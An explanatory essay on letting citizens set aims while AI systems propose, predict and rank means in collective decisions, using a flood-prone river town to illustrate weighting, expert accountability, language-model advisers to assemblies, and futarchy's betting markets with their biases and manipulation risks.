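# Human aims, AI proposals: who should set objectives and who should propose means in collective decisions

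## What does it mean for people to set the aims and AI to propose the means?

A collective decision is a choice that a group makes together, such as a council adopting a flood plan, a parliament passing a tax, or a cooperative voting on what to do with its surplus. Any such choice raises two questions, what the group wants and which action would achieve it. In many proposals for using artificial intelligence (AI) in government, people answer the first question, and an AI system answers the second by working out possible actions and ranking them. In recent proposals the system is often a language model, the kind of AI that produces text and is used in chatbots.

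The division between setting aims and proposing means is older than AI. In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, Sætra (2020) describes a form of technocracy, or rule by technical experts, in which politicians or the people decide what a good society is and the experts have authority only over the policies for achieving it. Sætra then gives the experts' role to AI. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) draw a similar line for research in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*. Even if AI were better than human researchers at the core tasks of science, they would leave accountable humans to judge which questions matter and what findings mean.

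An aim (or objective) is a result that a group wants for its own sake. A means is an action or policy that the group chooses because it expects it to help achieve its aims. The same thing can be either. For example, a restored wetland is a means for people who only want it to keep their cellars from flooding, and an aim for people who would want it even if the river never flooded.

### The steps of a collective decision

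Decision analysts routinely divide decisions into parts. In the US Geological Survey's *Structured decision making*, every decision consists of objectives, options and predictions of outcomes, and the analyst studies each separately. *Structured decision making remains underused in ecological restoration despite opportunities* describes six steps: defining the problem, setting objectives, identifying alternatives, estimating consequences, weighing trade-offs, and making a decision that managers carry out and monitor. A slightly different division, into eight parts, helps show which parts go to people and which go to AI.

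| Step | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| State aims | The group says what it wants | People |
| Set weights | The group says how much each aim counts against the others | People |
| Generate options | Someone thinks up complete courses of action | AI |
| Predict effects | Someone estimates what each option would do | AI |
| Rank | Someone orders the options by how well they serve the weighted aims | AI |
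| Describe | Someone puts the options into words, figures or pictures | AI |
| Choose | The group adopts an option | People |
| Review | The group compares results with predictions and revises its aims, weights or choice | People |

The steps need not happen only once or in a fixed order. In a design from *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), participants in a community investment decision look at the predicted consequences of prioritising energy output or land preservation before they settle on a goal. The AI system keeps working to the old goal until the group formally authorises a new one, so merely exploring other goals does not change what the system does.

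Governments already divide this work between groups of people. The British Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) covers methods for choosing between options when objectives conflict. It separates "decision stakeholders", whose preferences go into the calculation, from subject matter experts, who advise on how each option performs. The experts should not express preferences in that role, and analysts should not rely on the stakeholders' judgement about performance. When people set the aims and AI proposes the means, AI takes the experts' role and usually comes up with the options as well.

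"Propose" covers four jobs: generating options, predicting their effects, ranking them and describing them. A system can do one well and another badly. In a town that floods, a system that is poor at generating options might never suggest raising the houses on stilts, even if it forecasts the effects of a flood wall well. One that is poor at predicting might overestimate how well the wall would work. Ranking takes the options, predictions and weights as given, so a resident with a calculator can often catch a mistake in it. Describing involves framing, which is how someone presents an option, as distinct from what the option contains. For example, "the town will pay forty families to move" and "the town will clear forty homes" can describe the same plan.

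This work can be divided among several AI systems. In Eric Drexler's "open agency" model, some systems produce diverse proposals, others critique them to help select among them, and others carry out the result. Which job the machine takes can also matter. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* describes an experiment in which thirty people ran a simulated control task with different parts of it automated. Under normal conditions, automation helped most when the machine carried out the actions. Performance was worse when person and machine generated options together than when either did so alone. A simulated control task differs greatly from the work of a town council, so the finding is mainly a reason to distinguish between kinds of AI assistance.

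### The river town

Suppose a town lies on a river that floods. Its residents have three aims: safety, low cost, and keeping people in their homes. An AI system proposes three options: building a wall along the bank, buying out the owners on the lowest streets and clearing the houses, or restoring a wetland upstream to hold back water. Each option gets a score on each aim, from 0 for the worst result in the range the town cares about to 1 for the best.

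| Option | Safety | Low cost | Homes kept | Total, weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Total, weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | **0.76** | 0.69 |
| Buyout | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Wetland | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.66 | **0.74** |

A weight is how much one aim counts against another when the town cannot have both in full. The weights add up to 1. An option's total $V$ is the sum of its scores $v$, each multiplied by the weight $w$ of that aim:

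$$V = w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + w_3 v_3$$

With a weight of 0.6 on safety and 0.2 on each of the others, the wall scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.76 and comes first. If the residents put 0.4 on safety and 0.3 on each of the others, the wetland comes first and the wall second. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so two residents could agree on every score in the table and still want different things built.

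With the same scores, any of the three options can rank first, depending on how much the town cares about safety. If the other two aims share the remaining weight equally, the wetland ranks first when safety's weight is below about 0.47, the wall from there up to about 0.71, and the buyout above that.

A weight also means little without the scale it applies to. Suppose the system rescaled each column so that the worst of the three options on that aim scored 0 and the best scored 1, and the residents kept their weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The buyout would now beat the wall, by 0.667 to 0.655. The safety scale used to span twice the gap between the wetland and the buyout. Now it spans only that gap, so a weight of 0.6 overcounts it. The Government Analysis Function recommends "swing weighting" for this reason. Stakeholders consider the swing from worst to best on each criterion and say how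 much that swing matters to them, rather than how important the criterion sounds. Its guide gives safety as an example of a criterion that can attract a very high weight even where the worst and best levels differ only a little.

The scores also contain a judgement. The guide separates performance, a level on some metric (a measurable quantity that stands in for an aim), from value, which is how much people want that level. In its sample curve for a crisis response service, going from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points of value out of 100, while going from 180 to 200 adds about 10. For the river town, the metric might be the number of houses under water in a once-a-century flood. The AI system's job is to predict that number, and the residents' job is to say how much better ten flooded houses are than thirty. A safety score of 0.9 depends on both the prediction and this judgement, which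 the river town example assumes the residents have already made.

British officials would also object to including cost in the table's weighting. They would set it against the weighted benefits at the end. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, which supplements the government's manual for appraising public spending, restricts the method to cutting down a long list of options and calls for cost-benefit analysis of the short list. Adding up scores also assumes that the trade-off between any two aims does not depend on the level of a third. A simple sum may not represent the preferences of a resident who, when asked how much safety they would give up to keep the homes, answers "it depends what it costs".

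The table treats the predictions as certain, too. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, give a more general form that drops this. A decision-maker picks an action $x$, the world turns out to be in some state $\theta$ (a great flood, say, or none), and the payoff is $u(x, \theta)$. A prediction $s$ changes the probabilities $F$ of the states, and the best action is the one with the highest expected payoff:

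$$\max_x \int u(x, \theta)\, dF(\theta \mid s)$$

Machines supply the prediction. The three economists call finding out $u$ "judgment", and they assume that it requires a human. In their example, a bank has to decide whether to accept a credit card transaction. A machine can estimate the probability of fraud, but the bank still has to determine how bad it is to refuse an honest customer compared with letting a thief through.

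The residents' weights and value curves are a compact way of writing down $u$, so people don't have to judge every option under every possible flood. A system can use them to score any option it comes up with, including one that no resident has looked at. Public bodies already rely on this when they invite tenders, because they fix the criteria and weights before they know what the bidders will offer.

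### A weak and a strong version

Once a system can score options by itself, how much people still do after stating their aims is an open question. In the weak version, the AI system suggests options, and people may add others or refuse any of them. The river town's council would see all three options with their scores. A resident could add raising the houses to the list, and the council could vote for the wetland even though the wall ranked first.

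In RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025), for example, researchers at the American policy research organisation had a language model draft a strategy against violent crime. The prompts set out objectives, resource limits and the concerns of simulated stakeholders, whose comments the model then used to revise the draft. RAND considers such drafts suitable only for starting a discussion within a larger, human-driven process. Some working systems, such as that of the Japanese party Team Mirai, are also of the weak kind. According to Existential Hope's *Supercooperation*, the party uses AI to draft proposals from citizens' problems, and a draft becomes official only if enough citizens back it.

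The value of a right to reject AI proposals depends on the conditions around it. Heidari and Mohseni want people to set the standards for judging proposals and to have reasons they can state for endorsing the ones they adopt. They also want people to keep real authority to reject a proposal, and to override the AI openly so that others can contest the override.

In the strong version, people state aims and AI settles the rest. Sætra gives the fullest account of this version in a thought experiment called the magical decision box. A society finds a box of unknown origin that takes in goals and constraints and gives back answers. Rigorous tests show that it makes much better policies for those goals than human experts do, but nobody can work out how. Sætra asks whether the society should use the box, and whether AI could one day fill the same role. The answer is a qualified yes, provided that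 people keep democratic control over fundamental values, someone is accountable, and there are backup and control mechanisms in case the system fails. Sætra presents this as an extreme case and did not think the AI of 2020 could support it.

In the strong version, the river town votes on how much safety matters, and the wall is then built without a vote on the wall itself. If the other two aims split the remaining weight equally, lowering safety's weight from 0.48 to 0.46 would change the result from the wall to the wetland. The choice might not even happen at a single moment, since Sætra imagines policies that keep adjusting as people's preferences and behaviour change.

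It is less clear than it looks whether setting the weights is part of the people's role. The residents can state their aims completely by saying "We want to be safe, spend little and keep our homes" without deciding between the wall and the wetland. If they stop there, the system has to supply the weights, which determine the result.

### The two assumptions

Both versions of the division rest on two assumptions. One is that values can be separated from facts and means. A group has to be able to say what it wants, and how much, before it has gone through the options. The AI system has to be able to generate, rank and describe options, and predict their effects, without adding its own value judgements about what is good or more important.

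The other assumption is that whoever draws up the options does not thereby decide the outcome. In the weak version, people choose from a menu of options that the proposer draws up. The proposer's agenda power, the influence that comes from deciding what people vote on and in what order, has to be small enough that the choice is still the group's. In the strong version, people have no menu, so the aims and weights they state must by themselves determine the result closely enough that two competent systems with the same instructions would arrive at much the same policy.

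## Why let citizens choose the aims and leave the means to others?

Governments have long employed people to find means to aims that someone else has set. The German sociologist Max Weber described such officials in his lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919). Weber's civil servant may object to an order, but if his superior insists, he carries it out as conscientiously as if he agreed with it. The politician takes sides and answers personally for the result. Weber also knew how this arrangement could go wrong, and in *Economy and Society* he compared a political master facing trained officials to an amateur facing experts.

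The philosopher Thomas Christiano gives the job of setting aims to all citizens, most of whom have other work to do, unlike Weber's full-time politicians. *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* (Christiano 2015) restates a view he first set out in 1996, that citizens are "in the driver's seat" if they determine a society's aims and the rest of the political system faithfully pursues those aims as well as it can.

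Christiano defines citizens' aims as "all the non-instrumental values and the trade-offs between those values" (quoted in Ivanković, 2015, *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture*). In the river town's terms, the values are aims and the trade-offs are weights, so the residents would set both. Christiano (2019), in *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, adds that these choices must be definite enough to guide policy and can include rights as well as results. For example, the residents could rule out forced evictions without knowing anything about flood engineering. They could not choose aims that conflict with the values underlying democracy itself.

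In a large society, citizens mostly choose between packages of aims that parties and interest groups have put together. Ivanković compares the citizens' role to a consumer's. Monetary policy in many countries is a fairly close example of citizens choosing the aims and leaving the means to others. Christensen, Holst and Molander (2022), in *Expertise, Policy-making and Democracy*, discuss arrangements in which an elected legislature sets a central bank's objectives and reviews its work, while the bank decides on interest rates.

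### Christiano's reasons

One reason is that few citizens would have time for anything else if they all had to learn enough to work out which policies would achieve their aims. That takes "an immense amount of social science", according to Christiano's entry *Democracy* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But everyone has daily, first-hand experience of thinking about what they value, so they have a better chance of forming sound beliefs about aims.

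Another reason is political equality. Christiano accepts that an individual may recognise someone else as wiser about aims, but he argues that a society has no public standard for identifying such people, because citizens disagree deeply about values and how to order them. If the state gave extra votes to the supposedly wise, everyone else would have good reason to think that it counted their interests for less. This argument is harder to refute than the one about experience because it doesn't depend on voters being good at choosing aims.

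Christiano also argues that dividing the work gives citizens more control. Direct democracy, in which citizens vote on the policies themselves, may share power more equally, but he thinks it would use knowledge so poorly that there would be little power to share. With a division of labour, some people have more influence than others, but even the least powerful are likely to have more than under direct democracy.

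### Keeping the experts faithful

All of this assumes that legislators and experts pursue the citizens' aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry identifies "a huge principal/agent problem" here. A principal-agent problem arises when someone acts on your behalf, knows more about the work than you do, and may not want what you want.

Christiano relies on four safeguards, which Prijić-Samaržija (2015), in *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy*, sets out:

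- **Solidarity.** Citizens can put some trust in experts who share their political aims and their general sense of how to achieve them.
- **Overlapping understanding.** An economist explains a theory to a policy analyst, who explains most of it to a politician or journalist, who explains some of it to the public. Each person in the chain knows enough to catch some of the mistakes or dishonesty of the one before.
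- **Competition.** Experts attached to rival parties look for evidence and arguments that their opponents have ignored.
- **Sanctions.** Experts who are incompetent or unfaithful can lose their reputation, their political support and their jobs.

Prijić-Samaržija points out that these safeguards could all work without citizens knowing it. Citizens would then obey decisions on blind trust. She wants them to have evidence that the experts and procedures deserve their trust, even if they can't follow the experts' reasoning.

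Christiano accepted the criticism. He had resisted such a requirement because he thought citizens would need much of the experts' knowledge to meet it. He now argues that the safeguards can supply the evidence by setting off "alarm bells". If a party relies on seriously deficient science, other scientists have an incentive to expose it, and citizens can notice the alarm without understanding the science. He concedes that citizens can't judge many of the disagreements between experts. So if no alarm sounds, they can conclude only that the advice is not seriously deficient, and much mediocre advice could pass that test.

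### Brennan's objections

The philosopher Jason Brennan would give the vote only to citizens who pass a competence test. He attacks Christiano's division of labour in *Values-Only Voting?*, a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians that draws on his book *Against Democracy*. He starts with the example of a yacht whose owner names the destination and whose captain does the sailing. The owner may not know whether a better captain would have been faster, but can at least see whether the boat has reached Bermuda or Haiti.

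Voters often can't tell how well a party has pursued the aim they chose. Brennan imagines that they elect a Full Employment Party, whose only goal is to reduce unemployment, and that unemployment then doubles. The party may have governed badly, or it may have done as well as anyone could in terrible conditions. To tell which, voters would need the social science that Christiano says they lack. Brennan adds that people who leave the choice of means entirely to others might become even worse at judging means.

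The river town would have the same trouble with its wall. Suppose that a sound wall fails only in a once-in-a-century flood, while a badly designed one fails in a once-in-twenty-years flood. The sound wall has about a 10% chance of failing within ten years, since $1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 0.10$. The bad one has about a 60% chance of lasting the ten years, since $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. If the residents start out thinking that either wall is equally likely, ten years without a failure should raise their confidence in the wall only from 50% to 60%:

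$$\frac{0.904}{0.904 + 0.599} \approx 0.60$$

Christiano answers worries about voter ignorance, such as Brennan's, by noting that people rely on mechanics and doctors without understanding their reasons. In surveys, between 30% and 60% of people get basic political questions wrong, but they do no better on questions about the food they eat and the machines they use, and they still manage to serve their own interests. He argues that what matters is whether they get reliable cues from others.

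The doctor is a better comparison than the mechanic. A driver soon finds out whether the car runs, but a patient who gets worse often can't tell whether the treatment was wrong or the illness was severe, and has to depend on second opinions and professional discipline. Brennan objects that if citizens were good at sorting through expert evaluations, they would hardly need Christiano's scheme. I think that goes too far, because someone who can't operate may still be able to choose a surgeon sensibly.

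Choosing gets harder when the experts disagree. Christensen and colleagues discuss the clues that the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggests laypeople use: how well each expert argues, whether other experts agree, what their track records are, and whether they have interests or biases. Agreement counts for more if the experts reached their conclusions independently. These clues would help voters reject a crank, but they would help much less if two respected economists disagreed about why unemployment had doubled.

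Christiano also appeals to the record of democracies, which tend to avoid famine, protect human rights and stay out of wars with one another. He cites the economic historian Gavin Wright, who argues that Black Americans and poor white people in the South regained significant public resources soon after the Voting Rights Act of 1965. In Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *NDPR Discussion of Against Democracy* (2017), Brennan agrees that democracy has been the best form of government so far, but thinks research on voters' shortcuts vindicates it only by setting very low standards.

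The record is good evidence for letting people vote but weaker evidence for Christiano's division of labour, because voters in those democracies chose between parties that offered means as well as aims. The southern case also involved results that people could see, such as money for schools. Brennan's yacht objection is strongest where results appear slowly or depend heavily on luck, as with flood protection and unemployment.

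Brennan also doubts that voters are any better at choosing aims than means, because bias, partisanship and the lack of any incentive to think carefully affect both. He adds that many university students can't grasp the basics of political philosophy even when their grades depend on it. This is weak evidence, since a resident could fail a philosophy exam and still know how much safety she would give up to stay in her house. The point about partisanship is stronger, because people may adopt a party's values as uncritically as they adopt its economic views.

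That weakens Christiano's argument from experience but not his argument from equality. Even if some people choose aims better than others, citizens have no agreed way to identify them, and they would have the same problem identifying an AI system that judges values well. This is unlikely to persuade Brennan, who regards democracy as a tool to be judged by its results. The two philosophers disagree about whether an equal say matters apart from its results, and better evidence about voters would not settle that.

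Brennan's remaining objection is that people can't form reasonable aims without knowing the trade-offs between them. A voter choosing between a party that favours the environment and one that favours economic growth needs some idea of how much of each the country must give up for the other. Christiano allows for some learning, since citizens can rethink their aims once they see that society has done what it can to achieve them and what the resulting society is like. This works better for decisions that are easy to reverse, such as setting a tax rate, than for demolishing a street of houses.

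Experts could instead explain the trade-offs beforehand. The philosopher Cristina Lafont once criticised Christiano's split as too simple, because laws affect fundamental rights and so need justification among citizens. But as Christensen and colleagues report, she came close to accepting it when writing about the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020. She argued that doctors and economists could describe the hard choices, but citizens had to decide which economic risks were worth taking to save lives. This answers Brennan only if people can understand such advice and experts can give it without steering them. Citizens would also have to consult the experts before they finish setting their aims.

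### When the expert is an AI

In *Machine Advisors*, Špecián (2024) asks whether language models could replace human experts as advisers to a democratic assembly. He imagines several hundred elected representatives who consult experts, deliberate and then vote by majority. The models would replace people only in the consultation, so this is a weak version of the division between human aims and AI proposals.

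Špecián argues for the models largely because they are easier to consult than human experts. Human experts are scarce and expensive, and representatives mostly hear from them through written reports and formal hearings. Few representatives have their own expert teams, and lobbyists may offer selective information. A language model can answer every representative at once, at any hour, and take as many follow-up questions as they like. It can put technical work into plain language and draw on several disciplines, whereas a human specialist might be reluctant to go outside their own. Councillors in the river town could keep asking why the wall scored 0.9 for safety until they understood.

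This would shorten Christiano's chain of explanation, since a councillor would no longer need an analyst or a journalist to interpret the economist. But the analyst and the journalist also checked the economist's work. When one model both gives the advice and explains it, a clear explanation is little evidence that the advice is sound. Špecián also notes that people understand little about how the models arrive at their answers. In 2024 he could treat the models as conveying knowledge that human researchers had produced. Models now produce new research, so in some fields fewer people may understand enough of it to catch a mistake.

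Competition between experts might suffer as well. Špecián expects private consultation to make representatives more independent of one another. If a model misleads one of them, the others are unlikely to make the same error, and such individual errors tend to cancel out in a vote. The reasoning resembles Condorcet's jury theorem, which concerns majority votes on questions with one right answer. If voters decide independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its advantage grows with the size of the group.

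The trouble is that representatives who consult the same model may share its errors. Take an assembly of 101 members who simply follow their advisers, each of whom is right 60% of the time. With 101 independent advisers, the majority is right about 98% of the time. With one adviser for everybody, it is right 60% of the time. Three independent models, each advising about a third of the members, raise that only to about 65%:

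$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648$$

Real representatives would bring their own knowledge and argue with one another, which should catch some mistakes. Human experts are not fully independent either, since they face pressure to conform to their peers, as Špecián himself describes. But the calculation shows why the number of separate advisers matters more than the number of people consulting them.

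Špecián suggests consulting several models with different training data and treating disagreement between them as a warning. This check will miss any mistake the models share. He also adapts a proposal by the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, who wants expert committees to publish dissenting opinions alongside their recommendations. One model could recommend the wall, and another could set out the best case against it and identify the assumptions and value judgements behind the recommendation. A single model can criticise its own advice, but Špecián expects better results from using different models.

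Solidarity is harder to reproduce. A voter may trust an economist who has spent years working for the voter's party. A model's values come largely from its training, and Špecián worries that its builders could impose their own values on an assembly through the model's advice. They could do this by influencing what the model leaves out or emphasises, even if everything it says is true. Ivanković raises a related concern about human "choice architects", who influence decisions by how they present them. Špecián would have democratic bodies approve the ground rules for models that advise assemblies, so that companies don't set them alone.

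Sanctions change the most when a model replaces a human expert. Špecián sees an advantage in models having no careers to advance or industry ties to protect, but for the same reason, the threat of losing a job or reputation can't deter them. An official who recommended a bad flood wall might never work in flood defence again. If a model recommended one, the town could stop using it and the company that built it could lose a contract, but one town's contract may matter little to a large company.

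The town would have to recognise bad advice before it could punish anyone for it, which is Brennan's problem again. AI may make bad advice somewhat easier to recognise. A council can put the same question to a model many times, in different words, and check whether the answer changes. It can also record the model's forecasts and compare them with what happens. Špecián proposes experiments that would compare human and machine advisers in simulated assemblies, partly on how well they forecast. A good record over many decisions would give citizens some of the evidence that Prijić-Samaržija asks for. But if the town builds the wall, it can check only the model's forecasts for the wall, not those for the buyout or the wetland.

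## Can rules of decision enforce the split between values and predictions?

A record of forecasts protects a town only if someone acts on it. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has proposed futarchy, a form of government in which bets on the effects of policies determine what the government does. In *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson 2013), elected representatives define a metric of national welfare and oversee its measurement, while speculators bet on which policies will raise it. Under the basic rule in Hanson's shorter manifesto, *Futarchy*, a proposal becomes law when a betting market clearly estimates that it would raise expected national welfare.

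This would turn Christiano's division of labour into a procedure. People would influence the aims by voting and the choice of means by betting.

### How the bets work

Suppose the river town's council defines an index from 0 to 100 that combines flood damage, taxes and the number of people still in their homes, and promises to measure it in ten years. Someone then proposes the wall.

1. The town creates an asset that will pay the index divided by 100, in dollars. If the index comes out at 70, each unit pays $0.70.
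2. The town opens two markets in this asset. Trades in the first count only if the town builds the wall, and trades in the second count only if it doesn't.
3. People trade. A hydrologist who expects an index of 66 with the wall will buy in the first market at any price below $0.66, which pushes the price up.
4. The price settles at $0.62 in the wall market and $0.58 in the other. Traders as a group expect an index of 62 with the wall and 58 without it, so the town builds the wall.
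5. The town refunds every trade in the no-wall market. Trades in the wall market stand. If the hydrologist bought at $0.62 and the index reaches 70, she gains 8 cents a unit. If it reaches only 50, she loses 12 cents.

Nobody has to judge afterwards whether the hydrologist gave good advice, which partly answers Brennan's worry that the Full Employment Party's voters couldn't tell bad government from bad luck. A single loss may still be bad luck, but over many bets, people who forecast badly tend to run out of money or stop betting. Anyone who spots a mistake in the price can profit by correcting it.

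Hanson points to the good record of such markets. Racetrack odds improve on the predictions of racetrack experts, orange juice futures improve on government weather forecasts, and betting markets beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its own printer sales. These are all forecasts of things that happen soon, whatever anyone decides, and the effect of a wall over ten years is harder to bet on.

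### Gaming the metric

A policy can improve a metric without serving the aims behind it. If the index counts flooded houses, demolishing the lowest streets improves it, whether or not anybody is better off. Traders have no reason to object, because they earn money by predicting the index. If they expect a bad policy to improve it, they should bet that way.

Hanson answers that governments already use imperfect metrics to guide policy. Economists use data to recommend policies they expect to raise gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces. He thinks representatives could improve on GDP by adding measures of happiness, inequality, health, leisure and the environment. His detailed design also lets traders veto a policy that they expect to seriously harm welfare as later representatives will define it.

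A broader metric would leave fewer gaps but give lobbyists more to fight over. A road builder could campaign to include miles of road in the metric, which would turn a means into an official aim. Some aims are also hard to put in any index. The town can count the people who still live in their homes, but it would struggle to measure what a neighbourhood loses when half its residents leave.

The economist Tyler Cowen, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, said he would bet against futarchy because "I don't think values and beliefs can be so easily separated." Part of this doubt is philosophical, since many descriptions of facts may already contain value judgements. Futarchy avoids some of that difficulty because it only requires people to use different procedures for values and beliefs, not to keep the two apart in their heads.

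But they can use the vote on values to get the policy they want. With the river town's earlier scores, raising safety's weight from 0.46 to 0.48 changed the winner from the wetland to the wall. A company that builds walls could therefore pay for a campaign about the importance of safety. Under futarchy, a vote to give safety more weight counts the same whether the resident cares about safety or just wants the wall.

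### Manipulating the price

The same company could try to swing the decision by trading in the market. Suppose honest traders expect an index of 55 with the wall and 58 without it, and the company buys in the wall market until the price reaches $0.62. The usual reply is that a trader who expects 55 can sell at $0.62 and gain 7 cents a unit on average, so the company has to keep buying at a loss to hold the price up.

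How well this works depends on how much money other traders will bet against a manipulator. A company that stood to earn $500,000 from the wall could buy about seven million overpriced units before its expected loss cancelled out the profit. A national market might absorb those purchases, but a town's market probably wouldn't.

Blocking a good policy can cost even less. An opponent of the wall can sell in the wall market until the price falls below the price in the no-wall market. If this works, the town doesn't build the wall and cancels those trades, so the opponent loses nothing on them. Other traders can stop this by buying, but they make money only if they push the price high enough for the town to build.

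Problems can come from proposals as well as from trades. Gelman (2005), in *Questions about Futarchy*, asks who may submit proposals, and *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* argues that proposers can distort prices so badly that human reviewers have to screen what reaches the market.

### Do the prices show what a policy would cause?

Another objection would apply even if the metric were perfect and nobody cheated. The price in the wall market is a forecast of the index *given that* the town builds the wall, but the town needs to know what building the wall would *do*. The two differ whenever the decision reveals something else about the world.

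Suppose the river is equally likely to be dangerous or calm, and that the wall adds 4 points to the index in either case.

| | Index without the wall | Index with the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous river | 43 | 47 |
| Calm river | 73 | 77 |
| Average | 58 | 62 |

Now suppose the council treats the prices only as advice. After trading ends, its engineers finish a survey of the river. The council builds the wall nine times out of ten if the river is dangerous, and one time out of ten if it is calm. Traders who know this will expect trades in the wall market to count mostly when the river is dangerous:

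$$\text{wall: } 0.9 \times 47 + 0.1 \times 77 = 50 \qquad \text{no wall: } 0.1 \times 43 + 0.9 \times 73 = 70$$

The assets trade at $0.50 and $0.70. A council that read these prices naively would conclude that the wall does 20 points of harm, when it actually does 4 points of good.

The blogger Dynomight set off a debate about this problem in 2025 by arguing in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that it persists even if the market makes the decision. The argument uses two coins. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads on each flip. Coin B is rigged to give the same result every time, and traders think there is a 59% chance that the result is heads. After a week of trading, someone flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refunds everyone who bet on the other coin.

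Coin A is the better choice, but a sensible trader will pay more for coin B because other people may discover whether B always lands heads or always lands tails. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and the trader will get a refund. If it always lands heads, the flip will go ahead and the trader will win. The refund removes most of the risk of being wrong about B.

Dynomight also proves that changing the payouts can't fix this as long as the market cancels bets whenever the final price is too low. Two traders might agree about everything that will happen if the bet goes ahead but disagree about what would have happened otherwise. They then expect the same payout and bid the same amount, even though they disagree about how good the option is. Dynomight still favours running more of these markets, but thinks people should treat the prices like observational statistics, as one piece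 of evidence to consider sceptically.

Hanson accepts that the prices can be biased but thinks the problem is avoidable. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he says he has discussed it since 1999, under the name "decision selection bias", and that it arises when new information appears after people set the price but before someone decides. He advises avoiding this order of events. The town could let the engineers trade, so that their knowledge affects the price before the decision, and announce the decision just before making it. If the right moment to decide is uncertain, the town could hold a new market at each possible moment and include waiting as an option.

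This works in the example. If the engineers have traded, the prices will be about $0.47 and $0.43 when the river is dangerous, and about $0.77 and $0.73 when it is calm. The town builds the wall in both cases, as it should.

Bolton Bailey's experiment with Dynomight's coins partly supports both sides. Bailey revealed the truth about coin B a day before the market closed. Until then, traders priced B well above A even though they knew A was more likely to land heads. By the close, the prices matched the coins' real chances. Dynomight replied that a market with a random closing time could keep the bias to the end. Hanson agreed that it would but said a town needn't run its markets that way.

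A later essay, *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, argues that good timing isn't enough, because traders can create the bias themselves. Suppose someone proposes an enormous bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. It would waste half a billion dollars. But if traders believe that a market would approve the bull only in good times, approval becomes a sign of a strong economy. Contracts that count only if the city builds the bull then become more valuable, which helps get it approved. Policies that people associate with bad times, such as bailouts and perhaps flood walls, suffer the opposite bias.

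Making some decisions at random could break the link between the decision and the state of the world. Hanson, in *Decision Selection Bias*, suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that the market would otherwise accept. He says this should correct the estimates for not adopting a proposal but could leave some bias in the estimates for adopting one. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* finds that deciding a small share of cases by coin toss hardly helps. In the earlier example, if the river town decided 5% of cases this way, the prices would move only from $0.50 and $0.70 to about $0.51 and $0.69.

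The town could instead count bets only when a coin toss makes the decision, and refund all the others. That removes the bias as long as the council ignores the prices the rest of the time. If it follows them, manipulation becomes very cheap. In the essay's example, 1% of cases are decided at random, and officials choose the higher-priced option in 80% of the rest. A contractor could then commit about 158 times the value of the contract to keeping the price high and still break even, because it would rarely have to pay for losing bets.

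Hanson's argument is stronger where a specific person or survey holds the missing information, since the town can publish it or let the person trade. The bronze bull is a harder case, but the essay concedes that the bias shrinks when traders already know a lot about the state of the economy. Prices near a well-announced deadline should reflect most of what traders know, so the decision itself would reveal less. Experiments are needed to measure how much bias would remain, and Hanson has said that he hopes to run some.

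### Trials

No country has tried futarchy. Some companies and cryptocurrency organisations have tried parts of it.

In the mid-2000s, Ford ran internal markets on whether customers would like possible new car features. The markets were advisory, and bets counted only if Ford tested the feature in market research. The economists Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz found that contracts with high prices were roughly accurate, while those with low and middling prices were far too optimistic. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* suggests that employees took a decision to test a feature as a sign that it must have some merit. But Ford told the economists that customers never saw some of the features, and that it may have unwound those bets. The data can't show how much of the optimism came from each cause.

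Cryptocurrency organisations have gone further and used market prices to make decisions. In 2025, the Optimism network ran a contest that used conditional markets to rank 23 grant applicants. The grants went to the five that traders expected to attract the most deposits to the network. The metric was total value locked, which is roughly the value of what users have deposited. Measured in dollars, it rises and falls with cryptocurrency prices, so a high figure can reflect a rising market as much as a good grant.

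Most such organisations have a simpler metric, the price of the tokens their members hold, which trade on exchanges. Strnad (2025), in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, argues that for organisations with economic purposes, the right decision is arguably the one that maximises this price. Confidence also matters unusually much in these organisations. If traders think a bronze bull will make a token more valuable, building it may do so. A town has many aims and no share price, and confidence alone won't stop its river from flooding, so futarchy's success in cryptocurrency would be weak evidence that the town should use it.

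### AI as the trader

The river town would probably struggle to find enough people willing to study its flood plans and bet on them. AI systems could fill that gap if they forecast well and cheaply, and they have improved quickly. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, which was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by about 20 points.

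Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Adding more bots didn't help either. A team of all 274 scored about 12 points per question below the professionals. A betting market might handle many weak bots better than a simple team does, because bots that keep losing have less money to move the price with.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that, on another test, AI models likely now forecast as well as people with exceptional forecasting records.

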